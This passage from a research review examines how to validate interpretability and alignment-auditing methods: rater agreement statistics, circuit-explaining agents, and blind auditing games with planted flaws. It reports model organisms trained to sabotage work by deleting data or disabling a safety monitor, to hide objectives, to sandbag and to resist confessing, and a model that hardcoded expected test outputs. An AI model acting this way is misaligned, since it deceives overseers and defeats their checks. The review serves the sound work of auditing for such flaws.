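and so $\kappa = (0.90 - 0.836)/(1 - 0.836) \approx 0.39$. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The low value reflects the raters' trouble with the features that matter. At least one of them called 14 features relevant, and they agreed on only 4 of those. If they had instead agreed that 45 features were relevant and 45 irrelevant, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would be 0.80.

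Shi and colleagues report only raw agreement. If both GPT-4o and the annotators had spread their ratings evenly over the five scores, they would agree 20% of the time by chance, and 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.75. If both had given a 1 to 85% of the features and spread the rest evenly, 80% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.26. The spread of GPT-4o's ratings for the 100 random features suggests that the actual kappa is closer to 0.75, but the full table of ratings is needed to be sure. Weighted kappa is more informative on a five-point scale, because it treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

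The same care applies whenever researchers cite a model's agreement with people to justify using it as a judge, as Hopkins and colleagues did when they chose GPT-5 to revise their labels.

### Published analyses as the expert standard

Researchers can compare an automated system's conclusions with experts' published findings instead of recruiting experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this for circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task inside a model. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another. In a well-known example, GPT-2 has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had already traced this to a circuit of heads with distinct roles.

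Haklay and colleagues collected six published analyses of circuits with 8 to 64 components. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received the list of components and had to work out what each one did. It could see which tokens a head attended to and which words the activations at a layer mapped to, and it could patch activations from one prompt into another. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched the explanations to the published ones.

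The agent's results looked competitive with the experts', though they rarely matched perfectly. But a simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass, did about as well. The matching could also count lucky guesses as correct. One circuit had only two published groups, so a random match would be right half the time.

Haklay and colleagues found further reasons to distrust the apparent parity:

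- **The published answer can be wrong or incomplete.** One analysis described a head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. In 150 new passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the published label would lose points for being right.
- **The model may remember the answer.** When the researchers asked Claude about the GPT-2 circuit without giving it any data, it listed specific heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering it. During the analysis itself, Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so reading its explanations would not have revealed the problem.
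- **The answer may be easy to guess.** Claude also proposed a plausible algorithm for another circuit without running any experiments.
- **Matching conclusions ignores how the system reached them.** The agent tested its hypotheses on new prompts and the simpler system could not, but the comparison gave no credit for this.

To separate memory from reasoning, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Both systems did much worse once shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so they could not have relied on memory alone. With fewer shuffled results, performance barely fell. The systems may have recovered the pattern from the noisy data, or they may have relied partly on memory.

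Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers exchanged the weights that determine where each head looks, and separately those that determine what it writes. They measured how far each exchange shifted the probabilities of the next word, and averaged the two shifts to get a distance between the heads. A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. If $a$ is a head's average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is

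$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

For example, distances of 0.2 and 0.5 give a score of 0.6. A score near zero means the head fits another group about as well as its own. The table gives the average scores for five of the six circuits.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent (mean) | One-pass system (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
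| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping, but on three of the circuits the experts' groups scored clearly higher than the systems' average. Even the experts' scores are low on a scale that goes up to 1, so either the heads' roles overlap or the measure is crude. The measure also covers only the grouping, and a well-formed group can still have a false description.

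The researchers suggest using the measure to choose among repeated runs, which would make it a proxy objective. For the GPT-2 version of the Mary and John task, the rank correlation between the measure and agreement with the experts' groups was 0.74. For the Pythia version it was only 0.03, so choosing the highest-scoring run would have helped little or not at all.

### Blind auditing games

A planted flaw gives a more reliable answer to compare against. The NLA auditors looked for a hidden objective, to exploit the biases of reward models, which comes from a blind auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. In that game, four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20%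 to 99%.

An auditing game can measure how often auditors wrongly flag harmless models only if it includes some. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models without saying which were harmless. In the first phase, the team classified only one model correctly and flagged all three harmless ones.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor. They also included two harmless versions without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with the models. One human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and got all five right, which random guessing would achieve once in 32 tries.

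The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost that evidence when it combined thousands of summaries, many of which described milder misbehaviour. The human found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result is weak evidence about models that try to hide.

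### Auditing agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few skilled auditors to produce meaningful averages. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes language-model agents that can play the same game many times. An investigator agent with interpretability tools and access to training data won Marks and colleagues' game 13% of the time. It tended to stick to its first hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the improvement may come just from making more attempts.

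A second agent wrote tests for specified behaviours, which distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. A third agent looked for any worrying behaviour and found 7 out of 10 planted ones, but people had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced. Anthropic cautions that it developed the investigator on the same game it used for testing, so the investigator's results may be unrepresentative.

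To find out whether such results depend on the particular model, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

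The agent won 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the win rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued them.

The training method affected the agent's success about as much as the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Interpretability tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger version. A developer who tested a tool only on the easiest type could become too confident in it.

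Useful evidence from a tool didn't always help the auditing agent, so the quality of a tool's output is an imperfect proxy for how much the tool helps an auditor. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. An SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

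### What planted flaws can show about natural ones

Researchers can measure how often a method misses planted flaws, because they know what was there to find. They can show that a method finds some natural flaws, but not how many it misses. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose and refine possible biases of reward models. The method recovered known biases and found new ones. For example, Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly prefers responses with redundant spacing or invented content.

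The success rate on planted flaws may overstate or understate the rate on flaws that arise by accident. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, so a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops gradually over long training. But researchers often train model organisms directly to hide their flaws. Taylor and colleagues note that this may make them harder to detect than models whose flaws arise by accident, partly because a model trained this way need not reason in writing about its behaviour.

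The same flaw can look different in two models. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to have the objective from the original game, using a somewhat different training procedure. Asking the original model to continue a text about "the assistant" revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples, but this almost never worked on the replication. The replication team found an SAE feature that was active when their model exploited a bias, but in ordinary text the feature responded mainly to technical subjects such as chemistry. The team already knew what the model was hiding, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who did not know.

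*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* suggests choosing model organisms whose training resembles a plausible path to the natural flaw, because roughly similar training should produce roughly similar internal representations. For example, a model that learns to exploit its scoring during reinforcement learning is probably a better stand-in for a natural reward hacker than one trained on documents about reward hacking. The argument is reasonable, but nobody can confirm that the representations match until someone finds the natural flaw.

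### A checking protocol

These studies suggest a procedure for anyone who has searched a dictionary and wants experts to check the result:

1. **Write the question down first.** Before anyone sees the features, define the property and the rating scale, with examples of near misses. Ask separately whether a feature concerns the property and whether its activity indicates that the property is present, since a feature for refusals and a feature for harmful requests are both relevant to safety.
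2. **Mix in random features.** Combine the selected features with an equal number of random ones that are active about as often, shuffle them, and hide which are which. If raters call 60 of 100 selected features relevant and 20 of 100 random ones, the selection is responsible for a difference of 40, not 60.
3. **Use held-out examples.** Show passages that played no part in the search, including some with weak or no activation. Have the raters predict which further passages will activate the feature, and score the predictions.
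4. **Keep the raters independent.** Use at least two, and report their number and expertise. They should not know which method selected a feature or what the other raters answered.
5. **Report the disagreements.** Publish the full table of ratings along with raw agreement and kappa, using the ratings from before any discussion. Features that divide experts may show that the definition is unclear.
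6. **Check any model judge where it matters.** If a language model does most of the rating, compare it with people on the selected features as well as on a random sample.

Rating 100 selected and 100 random features would take each person less than seven hours at two minutes per feature, not counting the time for predictions. Experts' limited time is therefore not a good reason to skip this check on a shortlist, though it rules out checking a whole dictionary this way.

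If agents carried out the search, the raters should also see the experiments that failed. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that agents with stronger underlying models usually proposed well-grounded hypotheses, but often failed to test them properly because their plans were incomplete or their code had errors. An expert who reads only the final explanation may find it convincing without realising that the decisive experiment never ran.

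Before relying on a detector to audit new models, a developer should also run a blind game with several kinds of planted flaw and some harmless models. The auditors should not know how many models are flawed, and they should record their confidence in each verdict before learning the answers.
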